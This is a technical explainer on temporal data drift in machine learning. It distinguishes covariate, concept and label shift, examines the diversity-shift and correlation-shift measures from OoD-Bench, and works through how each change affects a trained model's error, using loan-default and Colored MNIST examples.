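# Diversity shift and correlation shift: separating changes in inputs from changes in labelling over time

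## What can change when data change over time

A machine-learning model learns from past data, so its accuracy on new cases depends on how closely they resemble the old ones. Over months or years, this resemblance often fades. Temporal drift is any change over time in the joint distribution of inputs (the facts a model works from) and labels (the outcomes it has to predict). The joint distribution describes how often each combination of inputs and label occurs. The inputs can change, as when cases that used to be rare become common. The labelling can also change, so that the same inputs start to go with different outcomes. Either change can reduce accuracy, so a drop in accuracy alone does not show which one has occurred.

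In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, Hand (2006) followed 92,258 customers who took out unsecured 24-month loans from a major UK bank between January 1993 and November 1997. About 9% of them turned out to be bad customers. Hand applied a classification rule built on data from just before that period, without updating it, and found that its error rate rose over time. Because the rule stayed the same, the customers must have changed. This establishes temporal drift but doesn't show whether different people were applying or similar people were defaulting more.

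### Inputs, labels and expected loss

In the loan case, the input X is the application, which contains what the bank knows when it decides, such as income, existing debts and years in the job. The label Y is the outcome, either default or repayment. Labels can arrive late. A bank cannot be sure that a 24-month loan is good until 24 months have passed.

A predictor is a function that takes an input and returns a prediction. A loss function assigns a number to each possible mistake; the simplest assigns 1 to a wrong prediction and 0 to a right one. The expected loss, or risk, is the average loss over the whole population. Hardt and Recht (2021) write it in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* as E[loss(Ŷ(X), Y)], where Ŷ is the predictor, X is the input and Y is the label. Because the average is over X and Y together, expected loss depends both on how often each input occurs and on which labels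 come with it, and a change in either can change the expected loss.

### Two factorisations, three kinds of shift

Write Pₜ(X,Y) for the joint distribution at time t. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

Pₜ(X,Y) = Pₜ(X) Pₜ(Y|X) = Pₜ(Y) Pₜ(X|Y)

The joint distribution of applications X and outcomes Y can be written as P(X)P(Y|X) or as P(Y)P(X|Y). In the first version, we draw an application, then draw an outcome at the rate for applications of that sort. In the second, we draw an outcome, then draw an application from among the people who had that outcome. Both describe the same data, and Bayes' rule converts one into the other: P(Y|X) = P(Y)P(X|Y)/P(X).

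Data can change between an older stretch, the reference period, and a newer one, the current period. Covariate shift is a change in P(X), the mix of applicants. It is pure when P(Y|X) stays fixed, so that each sort of applicant defaults as often as before. Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), so that similar applicants default more or less often than before. It is pure when P(X) stays fixed. Label shift, which is based on the second factorisation, is a change in the class frequencies P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays fixed. For example, there may be more defaulters, but defaulters as a group look the same as before, and so do people who repay.

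The following invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose the bank records only whether an applicant has low or high debt. In the reference period, 20% of applicants have high debt and 10% of all loans default. In each of the other rows, the overall default rate has risen to 17.5%.

| | High-debt share of applicants | Default rate, low debt | Default rate, high debt | Overall default rate |
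|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference period | 20% | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Pure covariate shift | 50% | 5% | 30% | 17.5% |
| Pure concept shift | 20% | 10% | 47.5% | 17.5% |
| Label shift | 23.3% | 9.1% | 45% | 17.5% |

The overall default rate is not enough to distinguish these cases. The same problem arises with real loans. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) found that 15.6% of the 2013 loans in a public dataset from the lender LendingClub had defaulted, compared with 23.3% of the 2016 loans. They concluded that the cause could not be identified from the data.

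Label shift is a particular pattern of change in P(X) and P(Y|X), not a third kind of change alongside them. In the last row of the table, it changed the mix of applicants slightly and the default rate within each group considerably. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) point out in *Characterizing Concept Drift* that P(Y) cannot change unless P(X) or P(Y|X) does. Label shift has its own name because the second factorisation describes it so simply.

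However, much concept shift is not label shift. Webb and colleagues give the example of a factory that makes two products in equal numbers, each with a 10% defect rate. The factory then halves the first product's defect rate. P(X) does not change, so this is pure concept shift. But the first product's share of all defective items drops from a half to a third, so P(X|Y) changes too.

### The best possible predictor

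If the bank knew P(Y|X) exactly, it could find the predictor with the lowest expected loss one input at a time, as Hardt and Recht show. For each x, it would use the label probabilities to calculate the expected loss of each possible prediction, then choose the prediction with the lowest. How common x is doesn't affect this choice, because the choice at one input doesn't constrain the choice at another.

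Suppose turning away a good customer costs 1 and lending to a defaulter costs 4. The bank should then refuse an applicant whenever the probability of default is at least a quarter of the probability of repayment, which means a default probability of at least 20%. At the reference period's default rates, it lends to people with low debt (5%) and refuses people with high debt (30%).

Pure covariate shift leaves that rule unchanged, while concept shift may change it. In the table, the low-debt default rate doubles to 10% and the high-debt rate rises to 47.5%, but neither crosses the 20% line, so the best rule for accepting and refusing applicants stays the same. The best predictor does change for a bank that sets interest rates from an estimated probability of default. Under squared loss, the best prediction is the conditional mean of the label, as Simeone (2017) explains in *A Brief Introduction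 to Machine Learning for Engineers*. Here that mean is the default probability, which every concept shift changes for some applicants. Whether the best predictor changes therefore depends on the loss as well as the drift.

Label shift usually changes the probability of each class at a given input too. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) gives the probability of class i at input x as αᵢqᵢ(x) / Σⱼαⱼqⱼ(x), where αᵢ is the share of class i in the population and qᵢ(x) is the density of inputs within that class. Label shift changes the shares but not the densities, so the probabilities generally change at every input that more than one class can produce.

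*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) presents an example as covariate shift, with P(Y|X) unchanged. The example has one input and two classes, whose values cluster around −1.5 and 1.5. In the later data, the second cluster has moved to 0.5, and the best boundary between the classes has moved with it. But if each cluster is one class and the classes are equally common, an input of 0 was equally likely to belong to either class in the earlier data and is much more likely to belong to the second class in the later data. P(Y|X) has therefore changed, so the example contains concept shift and does not contradict the point about covariate shift.

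All of this holds only for inputs that can occur. The support of a distribution is the set of input or feature values that it can produce. If freelancers never applied for loans in the reference period, the old data contain no default rate for freelancers. An analyst can assume that they would have defaulted at today's rate, but no amount of reference data can confirm it. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) describes a drift monitor that can report a change in P(X), a change in P(Y|X), or, for periods whose supports barely overlap, a verdict of "incomparable". Oda argues that the data cannot show whether P(Y|X) is the same in such periods, so a report that only the inputs had changed would be unfounded.

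### Pure and mixed drift

The word "pure" comes from Webb and colleagues, who were objecting to stricter definitions. Moreno-Torres and colleagues had made purity part of the definition, counting a change in P(X) as covariate shift only if P(Y|X) stays fixed. They also limited covariate shift to tasks where the inputs cause the label, as they believed it does in card fraud, and label shift to tasks where the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. Webb and colleagues replied that most real tasks involve both causal directions, and that many learning algorithms use only correlations. They also wanted to describe a single episode of drift as including both kinds of change, which the stricter definitions rule out.

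This is useful because real drift is usually mixed. In a recession, for example, people short of cash apply for more loans, and borrowers of every sort lose jobs and miss payments. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought that simultaneous changes were rarer than separate ones, and considered them impossible to solve at the time. Later writers mostly disagree about the rarity. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020) say in *Learning under Concept Drift* that the two changes occur together in many real applications, and Holzinger and Colletti (2026) say in *Drift Happens* that the forms of drift rarely occur in isolation. These are judgements rather than counts. Oda did measure it, though only on one benchmark stream of insect-sensor data with five documented change points, and the monitor found both components in every drift.

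### Rival names

Research papers often use these terms with other meanings, and "concept drift" causes the most confusion. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, use it for any change in P(X,Y), as do Webb and colleagues and Lu and colleagues. Others use it only for a change in P(Y|X), including Holzinger and Colletti, and Lee, Frenk and colleagues (2025) in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, a study of software that estimates what students know. A report that a system "detected concept drift" may therefore mean only that the inputs changed, for example because different people started applying for loans.

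Writers who use the broad sense distinguish "real drift" from "virtual drift". Real drift is a change in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) also changes. Virtual drift is a change in P(X), but this term also has other meanings. Gama and colleagues collected several earlier ones, including an apparent change caused by an incomplete representation of the data, and a change in the data that shifts the decision boundary. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found that one paper had defined even "covariate shift" as a change in P(Y|X), the opposite of its usual sense.

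In forecasting, Zhao, Liu and Prakash (2025), in *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift*, use "temporal shift" to mean that the marginal distributions change and the conditional ones do not. This is close to pure covariate shift, except that in forecasting the inputs include past values of the target series. Holzinger and Colletti use the similar phrase "temporal distribution shift" for any change over time. A table of synonyms in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) lists "distributional shift" as a name for a change in P(Y|X), although most readers would take it to mean any change in the distribution.

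| Name in the literature | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| Dataset shift | Any difference between the joint distributions of two datasets (Moreno-Torres and colleagues) |
| Concept drift | Any temporal drift (Gama and colleagues), or concept shift only (Holzinger and Colletti) |
| Real drift, class drift | Concept shift |
| Virtual drift, covariate drift | Covariate shift, for some writers only in its pure form |
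| Prior probability shift | Label shift (Moreno-Torres and colleagues), though Webb and colleagues list it as a name for concept shift |
| Population drift | A change in the population that the data come from, with no commitment as to which factor moved (Hand) |
| Temporal shift | Roughly, pure covariate shift (Zhao and colleagues) |
| Distributional shift | Concept shift (*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*), elsewhere often any change |

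For any of these terms, the formula is a better guide than the name, because it shows which of P(X), P(Y|X), P(Y) and P(X|Y) the writer allows to change and which the writer holds fixed.

Diversity shift and correlation shift divide a change according to whether the feature values involved occur in only one of two datasets or in both. Neither term is a synonym for anything in the table.

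## Diversity shift and correlation shift: definition and estimation

The terms diversity shift and correlation shift come from research on image recognition, where a classifier often has to work on pictures unlike the ones it learned from. Some researchers tested their methods on images in a new style, and others on images in which a misleading clue, such as the background, was no longer reliable. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2020) noticed in *DecAug* that methods that did well on one kind of test often did badly on the other, and gave the two problems separate names.

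Their main example of correlation shift was Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. In the training images, 5s are usually green and 4s are usually red, while in the test images the colors are reversed, so a classifier that has learned to label green digits as 5 will fail. For diversity shift they used PACS, a collection of photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. A classifier is trained on three of these styles and tested on the fourth. They found both shifts in NICO, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles in various settings. Some settings are new in the test images, and some are correlated with particular classes. For example, birds tend to appear in someone's hand and dogs at home.

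*DecAug* described the two shifts in words and placed the datasets on an illustrative diagram. In *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021), which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2022, several of the same researchers gave a formula for each shift and a way to estimate both from data. ("OoD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning data from a different distribution than the training data.) They wanted to sort image datasets by their dominant shift before comparing training algorithms on them. Several of their choices make more sense for that purpose than for diagnosing models that get worse over time, which was not their aim.

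### What the definitions assume

Ye and colleagues compare a training set with distribution p and a test set with distribution q. For temporal drift, p can stand for the reference period and q for the current period.

They suppose that every input has causal features, which determine its label, and other features, which do not. A picture of an airplane gets the label "airplane" whatever the plane's colour, and whether it is on the ground or in the air. Shape is causal here and colour is not. They then make three assumptions:

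- The same labelling rule applies in both datasets, so it always gives the same label to the same input.
- Every value of the causal features occurs in both datasets and goes with the same labels in both.
- There is no label shift. Each class is equally common in the two datasets.

For anyone studying drift, the fixed labelling rule is the most important assumption. If it holds, P(Y|X) cannot change for the complete input, which excludes concept shift. The two measures can then detect only changes in P(X), meaning changes in which combinations of features occur. For the bank, a fixed rule would mean that two people with identical applications always have the same outcome, in any year. That is false even in normal times, and a recession would break the rule completely.

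The values of the non-causal features fall into two sets. p(z) and q(z) denote how common a value z is in each dataset, and p(y|z) and q(y|z) denote how often z has label y.

- S contains the values that occur in only one of the datasets, so that p(z)q(z) = 0.
- T contains the values that occur in both, but with different label probabilities.

A colour that occurs in both datasets with the same label probabilities meets the condition for causal features, so it belongs to neither set, even if it has become much more common.

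### The two formulas

Diversity shift adds up the differences in frequency over S:

D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

Correlation shift adds up the differences in labelling over T:

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

For a feature with separate values, such as a colour name, each integral is a sum.

In the first formula, one of the two frequencies is always zero, so their difference is the other frequency. Diversity shift is therefore the average of two shares: the share of the old data whose values have disappeared and the share of the new data whose values did not occur in the old data. If the datasets have no values in common, both shares are 1, and the factor of one half reduces their sum from 2 to the maximum of 1.

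The factor of one half serves a similar purpose in the second formula. The inner sum over labels reaches 2 when a feature value has switched completely from one set of labels to another. Halving it gives the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. With two classes, this distance is the size of the change in the probability of either class. If the share of red images in class 1 falls from 90% to 60%, the distance is 0.3.

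The square root weights each feature value by the geometric mean of its frequencies in the two datasets. Ye and colleagues included it so that features that hardly appear in either dataset contribute little. The weight is also small when a value is common in one dataset and rare in the other. A colour with a frequency of 0.5 in one and 0.005 in the other gets a weight of 0.05, whereas an ordinary average would give it about 0.25. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that other formulas would also be viable.

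Each measure can be proved to lie between 0 and 1, and the same proof shows that the two cannot add up to more than 1. Diversity shift equals the average share of the data that lies in S. Correlation shift cannot exceed the average share that lies in T, because a geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average. These two shares add up to 1, so if diversity shift is 0.9, correlation shift can be at most 0.1, however drastically the labelling has changed. A low correlation shift can therefore mean either that the labelling is stable or that the two periods have little in common to compare.

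### A worked example

Suppose the feature is colour, there are two classes, and blue appears only in the later data.

| Colour | Earlier frequency | Later frequency | Earlier P(y=1) | Later P(y=1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Green | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Blue | 0 | 0.2 | – | 0.5 |

Class 1 makes up half the data both times, so there is no label shift.

Only blue belongs to S. Diversity shift is ½ × 0.2 = 0.10.

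Red and green belong to T, and each has a weight of √(0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.447. For red, the probability of class 1 falls by 0.3 and that of class 0 rises by 0.3, so the inner sum is 0.6. For green, the changes are reversed, so the sum is also 0.6. Correlation shift is ½ × (0.447 × 0.6 + 0.447 × 0.6) ≈ 0.27.

If colour were the whole input, the total variation distance between the old and new P(X) would be ½ × (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.20. Diversity shift is half of that, because it includes the arrival of blue but not the decline of red and green.

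### Why these are not covariate shift and concept shift

Diversity shift and correlation shift are not equivalent to covariate shift and concept shift. Diversity shift ignores changes in the frequency of values that occur both before and after the shift, so it can miss a covariate shift completely. Suppose red, green and blue start with frequencies of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and move to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, while the probability of class 1 stays at 0.9 for red, 0.1 for green and 0.5 for blue. This is a large, pure covariate shift. Diversity shift is zero because no colour has appeared or disappeared, and correlation shift is zero because the class probabilities for each colour are unchanged.

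The change can still increase error. A predictor that predicts 1 for red and 0 for green, and guesses for blue, would be wrong 18% of the time at first and 34% later. An analyst who took "no diversity shift" to mean "no covariate shift" would rule out the real cause of the increase.

Correlation shift also differs from concept shift in that it can occur while the labelling rule stays the same. Suppose a digit's shape alone decides its label, with digits from 0 to 4 in class 0 and digits from 5 to 9 in class 1. In the earlier data, 90% of class 1 is red and 90% of class 0 is green. In the later data, both figures fall to 10%.

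Whether the inputs or the labelling have changed depends on what counts as the input. For a model that receives the whole image, the labelling is the same, since a 7 is class 1 in both periods whether it is red or green. Only the frequencies of the images have changed, with red digits from 5 to 9 falling from 45% of the data to 5%. This is pure covariate shift. For a model that receives only the colour, the same event is pure concept shift, because half of the inputs are red in both periods but the share of class 1 among red inputs drops from 90% to 10%. Correlation shift, measured on colour, is 0.8 in both cases.

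Whether a change counts as diversity shift or correlation shift can also depend on the choice of features. Suppose that colour and class match perfectly in the earlier data and are unrelated in the later data. With colour alone as the feature, diversity shift is 0 and correlation shift is 0.5. If the feature is instead the combination of colour and shape, half of the later images have combinations that never occurred before, such as a green 7. Diversity shift is then 0.25, and correlation shift is 0 because shape still determines the label. A date or serial number is an extreme case because every value in the current period is new, so diversity shift is 1 even if nothing else has changed.

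#### Label noise in Colored MNIST

The real Colored MNIST is less tidy than this example. The procedure described by Bai and colleagues relabels the digits 0 to 4 as class 0 and the rest as class 1, then flips 25% of the labels at random. It then colours the digits according to the labels after flipping, so colour carries some information about the label that shape does not.

Take a red image of a 7, and suppose that 90% of the images with label 1 are red, and 10% of those with label 0. Going by shape alone, the label is 1 with a probability of 75%. With the colour as well, Bayes' rule gives

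0.75 × 0.9 / (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) ≈ 0.96.

If the link between colour and label then reverses, the probability for the same red 7 becomes

0.75 × 0.1 / (0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9) = 0.25.

So P(Y|X) changes even when X is the whole image. P(X) changes too, as red images of digits 5–9 fall from 35% of the data to 15%, so the drift is mixed. If the colours had followed the shapes instead of the flipped labels, the probability that the label matches the shape, given the image, would have stayed at 75%, and the drift would have been pure covariate shift. Colored MNIST, the standard example of correlation shift, therefore violates the definition's requirement that the labelling rule stay fixed.

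#### What happens when the class frequencies change

Class frequencies usually change over time. Ye and colleagues point out that reweighting the examples can make a dataset satisfy the assumption of no label shift, and their own procedure samples every class equally often. This removes the difference in class frequencies, but it can change the apparent labelling.

In each version of the invented loan figures, the default rate rises from 10% to 17.5%, and the only feature is whether an applicant has low or high debt. Both debt levels occur in both periods, so diversity shift is always zero. Correlation shift depends heavily on whether the analyst first gives defaults and repayments equal weight.

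| Kind of change | Correlation shift, original class frequencies | Correlation shift, classes weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Pure covariate shift | 0 | 0.120 |
| Pure concept shift | 0.075 | 0.020 |
| Label shift | 0.065 | 0 |

When the two classes are weighted equally, pure covariate shift has by far the largest correlation shift, and pure concept shift has hardly any. To equalise the classes, the analyst must count each default 9 times in the reference period but only about 4.7 times in the current one, so groups whose default rates never changed appear to have different rates. Under label shift, the mix of people within each class stays the same, so equal weighting makes the two periods identical and the shift disappears.

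### Estimating the two shifts

With only a few colours, the formulas can be evaluated from a table of counts. Images have no ready-made list of features, so Ye and colleagues train a neural network to find some. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Train a domain classifier, which guesses which dataset an example came from. (Ye and colleagues call the datasets "environments".) One part of the network, the feature extractor, condenses the input into eight numbers. The other part receives these numbers together with the label and makes the guess. Including the label matters. In the shape-and-colour example, red is equally common in both datasets, so colour alone gives nothing away, but a red image with label 1 is much more likely to come from the earlier one.
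2. Estimate how common each combination of features is. Kernel density estimation places a small bell curve on every data point and adds the curves up, which produces a smooth density. The procedure fits one density to each dataset and a third to the two combined.
3. Separate S from T. Bell curves never quite reach zero, so the procedure needs a threshold for "absent". A point counts towards S if its density in either dataset is below 10⁻¹², and towards T if both densities are above 0.0005.
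4. Approximate the integrals by Monte Carlo integration, which averages over random points. The procedure draws 10,000 points from the combined density and divides each point's contribution by the combined density there, because common regions come up more often in the draw. For correlation shift it also fits a density to each class in each dataset, then uses Bayes' rule to get p(y|z) = p(y)p(z|y)/p(z).

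A point counts towards neither measure if the lower of its two densities is between the two thresholds, 10⁻¹² and 0.0005. Wider bell curves make the datasets overlap more and so reduce the estimated diversity shift.

The definitions cover only non-causal features, but the network can also learn causal ones. Ye and colleagues argue that this is harmless because causal features, by assumption, occur in both datasets with the same labels and so add nothing to either measure. But that assumption is often doubtful for data collected over time. If a recession raises the default rate among otherwise identical applicants, the domain classifier can detect the change, and the procedure will count it as correlation shift. The same estimate could result from a non-causal feature that no longer predicts default. The estimate does not distinguish between the two cases, although the first involves concept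 shift for the whole input and the second need not.

The procedure also needs labels from both periods, which the bank gets only after two years.

### How well the estimates hold up

Ye and colleagues checked their method on versions of Colored MNIST in which they controlled the colours. They set the strength of the link between colour and label to 0.1 in the first dataset and varied it from 0.9 down to 0.1 in the second. If this strength is the share of images whose colour matches their label, as in Bai and colleagues' procedure, the formula gives an exact value for colour to compare with each estimate.

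| Strength in the second dataset | Correlation shift from the formula | Ye and colleagues' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.67 ± 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.48 ± 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.34 ± 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.18 ± 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |

The estimates of correlation shift fell steadily to zero as the datasets became alike, though most were somewhat too low. Estimated diversity shift was correctly 0.00 throughout. When Ye and colleagues added blue to the second dataset only, diversity shift rose to 0.93 and correlation shift stayed at 0.00. Two general-purpose distances between distributions were much worse at detecting the changing link. One of them, the earth mover's distance, fell only from 0.08 to 0.06 as the link went from reversed to identical.

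This is good evidence that the method works when one obvious feature changes. The results were less stable on other data. Diversity shift cannot exceed 1, but the estimate for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, was 1.07 ± 0.80. On PACS, one network produced an estimate of 2.68. The procedure divides by a separately fitted density, and that step does not enforce the limit of 1.

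The estimates also depend on the choice of network. On Colored MNIST, the smallest network gave correlation shifts between 0.77 and 0.83 over five runs, and a much larger one of the same type gave 0.62 to 0.68. A t-test on these correlation estimates gives a p-value below 0.001. Ye and colleagues reported a p-value of 0.70 for this pair and concluded that the architecture made no significant difference, but that is the value one gets by pooling the correlation estimates with the diversity estimates, which are all close to zero and hide the difference.

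Training time had an even larger effect. On the same dataset, another network gave correlation shifts from 0.16 to 0.77 after 500 epochs (passes through the data) and from 0.82 to 0.98 after 4,000 epochs. A single estimate from one network is therefore weak evidence, especially for comparisons with other studies.

Another weakness was that the published results used the same thresholds for every dataset. According to the researchers' notes in the *OoD-Bench* code repository, these thresholds may not suit other data. The code now has an option that adjusts them until two samples from the same distribution give values near zero. A similar check for drift is to split the data from the reference period randomly in half and measure the shift between the halves.

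Recalibration changed one of the paper's more interesting results. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and ImageNet-V2 is a newer test set that looks almost the same, but classifiers do worse on it for reasons that are not fully understood. Ye and colleagues estimated a correlation shift of 0.49 between the two and suggested that this could help explain the drop in performance. With calibrated thresholds and the same formula, the estimate fell to 0.24. ImageNet-V2 has only ten images for each of its 1,000 classes, which is very few for estimating a density in eight dimensions. The researchers later merged the classes into 400 larger ones and changed the formula, and the estimate fell to 0.06.

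### The revised formula

The new formula comes from *OoDBench+*, a revised version that Ye, Li and a larger group published in 2025. According to the update notes in the *OoD-Bench* repository, diversity shift and correlation shift now add up to the squared Hellinger distance between the joint distributions of the label and the non-causal features. This distance is ½ Σ (√p − √q)², summed over every combination of feature value and label, and ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

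The change makes the two measures parts of a single total, which the old ones were not. It also changes what correlation shift means. For feature values that occur in only one dataset, the squared Hellinger distance equals the old diversity shift. If the two measures sum exactly to that distance and diversity shift keeps its old formula, correlation shift must include everything else, including changes in how common the values found in both datasets are.

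In the worked example with red, green and blue, the squared distance is about 0.164. Diversity shift still accounts for 0.10 of this, which leaves a correlation shift of about 0.06, compared with 0.27 under the old formula. In the example where only the colour frequencies changed, the old formula gave a correlation shift of 0 and the revised one gives about 0.09, although each colour kept the same link with the labels. The revised measure therefore captures that covariate shift, but under a name that suggests a change in labelling.

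Estimates from the two versions are not comparable. For DomainNet, another collection of images in several styles, the calibrated correlation shift is 0.11 with the old formula and 0.25 with the new one. A report that cites a correlation shift should state the formula and thresholds used.

### How later work uses the terms

Some researchers adopted the definitions largely unchanged. *ShiftKD* (2023), a benchmark for training small models to imitate larger ones, uses both categories and both measures. Others kept the name correlation shift but used their own definition or measure. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) describes correlation shift as a change in the correlation between the class label and "spurious attributes", and it proposes a different measure and links it to a model's error on new data.

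In fairness research, correlation shift has a narrower meaning. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) uses the term for a change in the relationship between the label and a group attribute such as gender. The researchers call concept shift the closest general category and say it can implicitly cover such a change when the input includes the group attribute. As in the shape-and-colour example, the classification depends on what the input includes.

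Other work has treated the two pairs of terms as nearly interchangeable since they were introduced. Bai and colleagues described their three datasets, including Colored MNIST, as representing different aspects of "covariant shifts". *GeSS* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for scientific data, lists *OoD-Bench* as covering covariate shift and concept shift. But *GeSS* defines concept shift as a change in the labels that go with the causal part of the input, which Ye and colleagues assume does not happen.

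*NICO++* (2023) plots PACS, Office-Home, DomainNet and NICO on two axes called covariate shift and concept shift. These datasets also appear in Ye and colleagues' results for diversity and correlation shift, but the two papers use different formulas, so a dataset's position on one chart does not give its position on the other.

In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) called diversity shift a generalisation of covariate shift. This is wrong under Ye and colleagues' formula, because a pure covariate shift can have a diversity shift of zero. Their own description is narrower than that claim, covering cases where the test data come from a region that the training data never covered and the process that generates the labels stays the same. In line with this description, they cut connected regions out of 40 tabular datasets, trained models on what was left and tested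 them on the missing regions. A model built from smooth curves lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a popular method based on decision trees. The finding is relevant to a bank that starts lending to a new kind of customer, but has little relevance to one where only the mix of familiar customers has changed.

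## What each change does to a trained predictor

A model that nobody retrains gives the same prediction for the same input as it did on its first day, but its expected loss can still change. Its conditional risk is its expected loss on inputs with a given value x. Its overall risk is the average of these conditional risks, weighted by how common each input is:

risk = Σₓ P(x) · E[loss(h(x), Y) | X = x]

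The overall risk of a model h is the average of its conditional risks at each input x, weighted by P(x). Pure covariate shift changes only these weights, while pure concept shift changes only the conditional risks.

### Two drifts with the same error

Suppose the inputs fall into two groups, A and B. The label is 1 for 90% of group A and 60% of group B, and the model predicts 1 for everyone, so it is wrong about 10% of A and 40% of B. If 80% of cases come from A, the model's error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16.

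| | Share of A / B | P(Y=1) in A | P(Y=1) in B | Old model's error | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference period | 80% / 20% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| The mix changes | 40% / 60% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| The labelling of B changes | 80% / 20% | 0.9 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

When the mix changes, 1 is still the more common label in both groups. The model already makes the best prediction for each, so retraining on these inputs produces the same model, however much data there is. Only a new feature that separates the 1s from the 0s within a group could help. When the labelling changes, the model is wrong about everyone in B. Relearning the labels in B cuts the error to 0.08, which is lower than before the drift because B has become perfectly predictable.

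Neither change has to raise the error. The error would fall to 0.10 if every case came from A, or if the original mix stayed the same and P(Y=1) in B rose to 0.9. Some concept shifts raise the error in a way that retraining cannot fix. If P(Y=1) in B fell from 0.6 to 0.51, the error would rise to about 0.18, but 1 would still be the best prediction for B.

### How covariate shift raises error

Under squared loss, the conditional risk at x has two parts:

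E[(Y − h(x))² | X = x] = Var(Y | X = x) + (E[Y | X = x] − h(x))²

The variance is noise that no predictor using these inputs can remove. The other part is the model's own error at x. Covariate shift raises the risk when inputs where either part is large become more common.

A change in inputs can raise a predictor's error even when its estimates stay exactly right, because more of the inputs may be hard to predict. In the invented loan example, 5% of low-debt applicants and 30% of high-debt applicants default. If the bank knows both rates exactly, its average squared error is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 on low-debt applicants and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on high-debt ones. When the high-debt share grows from 20% to 50%, the average over all applicants rises from 0.08 to 0.129.

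A change in inputs can hurt a model that is too simple to fit everywhere. Suppose the true relationship is y = x² and the inputs are 0, 1 and 2. No straight line passes through all three points, and the best-fitting line has its largest error where data are scarce. If inputs of 2 are rare in the older data and common in the newer data, a line fitted to the older data does badly on the newer data.

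| Share of inputs at 0, 1 and 2 | Squared error of the line fitted to older data | Squared error of the line fitted to newer data | Squared error of the true curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older data: 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Newer data: 10%, 45%, 45% | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0 |

When a model cannot express the true relationship between inputs and labels, its best fit depends on which inputs are common. In the classic analysis, *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, Shimodaira (2000) showed that, with enough data, the best correction is importance weighting, which weights each old example by the new density of its input divided by the old density.

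If the model can express the true relationship, the best parameters, like the best possible predictor, are the same for any mix of inputs. Tian (2024) gives a short proof in *Lecture 3* for models that predict a probability distribution for the label. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) shows that, for a large set of such problems, no method beats ordinary maximum likelihood fitted to the old data by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

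Even so, a model of the correct type can estimate its parameters poorly from a finite sample. The same paper shows that the extra loss is roughly proportional to Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, where n is the number of old examples and the matrices I_S and I_T measure how much information a typical old or new input gives about each parameter. The trace is large when predictions on the new inputs depend on parameters that the old inputs give little information about. For example, if 100 of a bank's 10,000 old loans went to freelancers, and 30% of freelancers default, the estimate of their default rate has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. This error adds little to the predictor's average loss while freelancers are 1% of applicants, but much more if they become half.

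It is less clear how much of this applies to large neural networks. They can fit very complicated relationships, but *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) found no systematic studies of what happens when such flexible models still fail to match the true function.

When **inputs never seen in training** appear, two models that agree on every old input can disagree on every new one, and the old data give no reason to prefer either. Suppose a group C appears and makes up 20% of current cases, while A and B keep their 80/20 ratio in the rest. A and B contribute 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.128 to the error. C can add anything from 0 to 0.2, depending on its labels and how the model extrapolates. If 30% of C have label 1, a model that predicts 1 for them has a total error of 0.268, and one that predicts 0 has 0.188. Dimitriadis and colleagues tested this kind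 of extrapolation in their comparison of smooth curves and decision trees.

### Why more old data cannot undo concept shift

More data from the reference period bring a flexible model closer to the old P(Y|X). After a concept shift, that is the wrong target. Under squared loss, a model that has learned the old relationship perfectly has an avoidable error of

E_new[(f_old(X) − f_new(X))²]

where f_old and f_new are the old and new conditional means of the label. The sample size does not appear in this formula.

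In the pure concept shift from the loan table, the default rate rises from 5% to 10% for low debt and from 30% to 47.5% for high debt. The bank's squared error rises from 0.08 to 0.13, almost the same as under the covariate shift. Perfect retraining would remove only 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.175² ≈ 0.008 of this error, about a sixth of the increase, even though the drift is entirely a change in labelling. The rest of the increase occurs because default rates closer to 50% make individual outcomes harder to predict.

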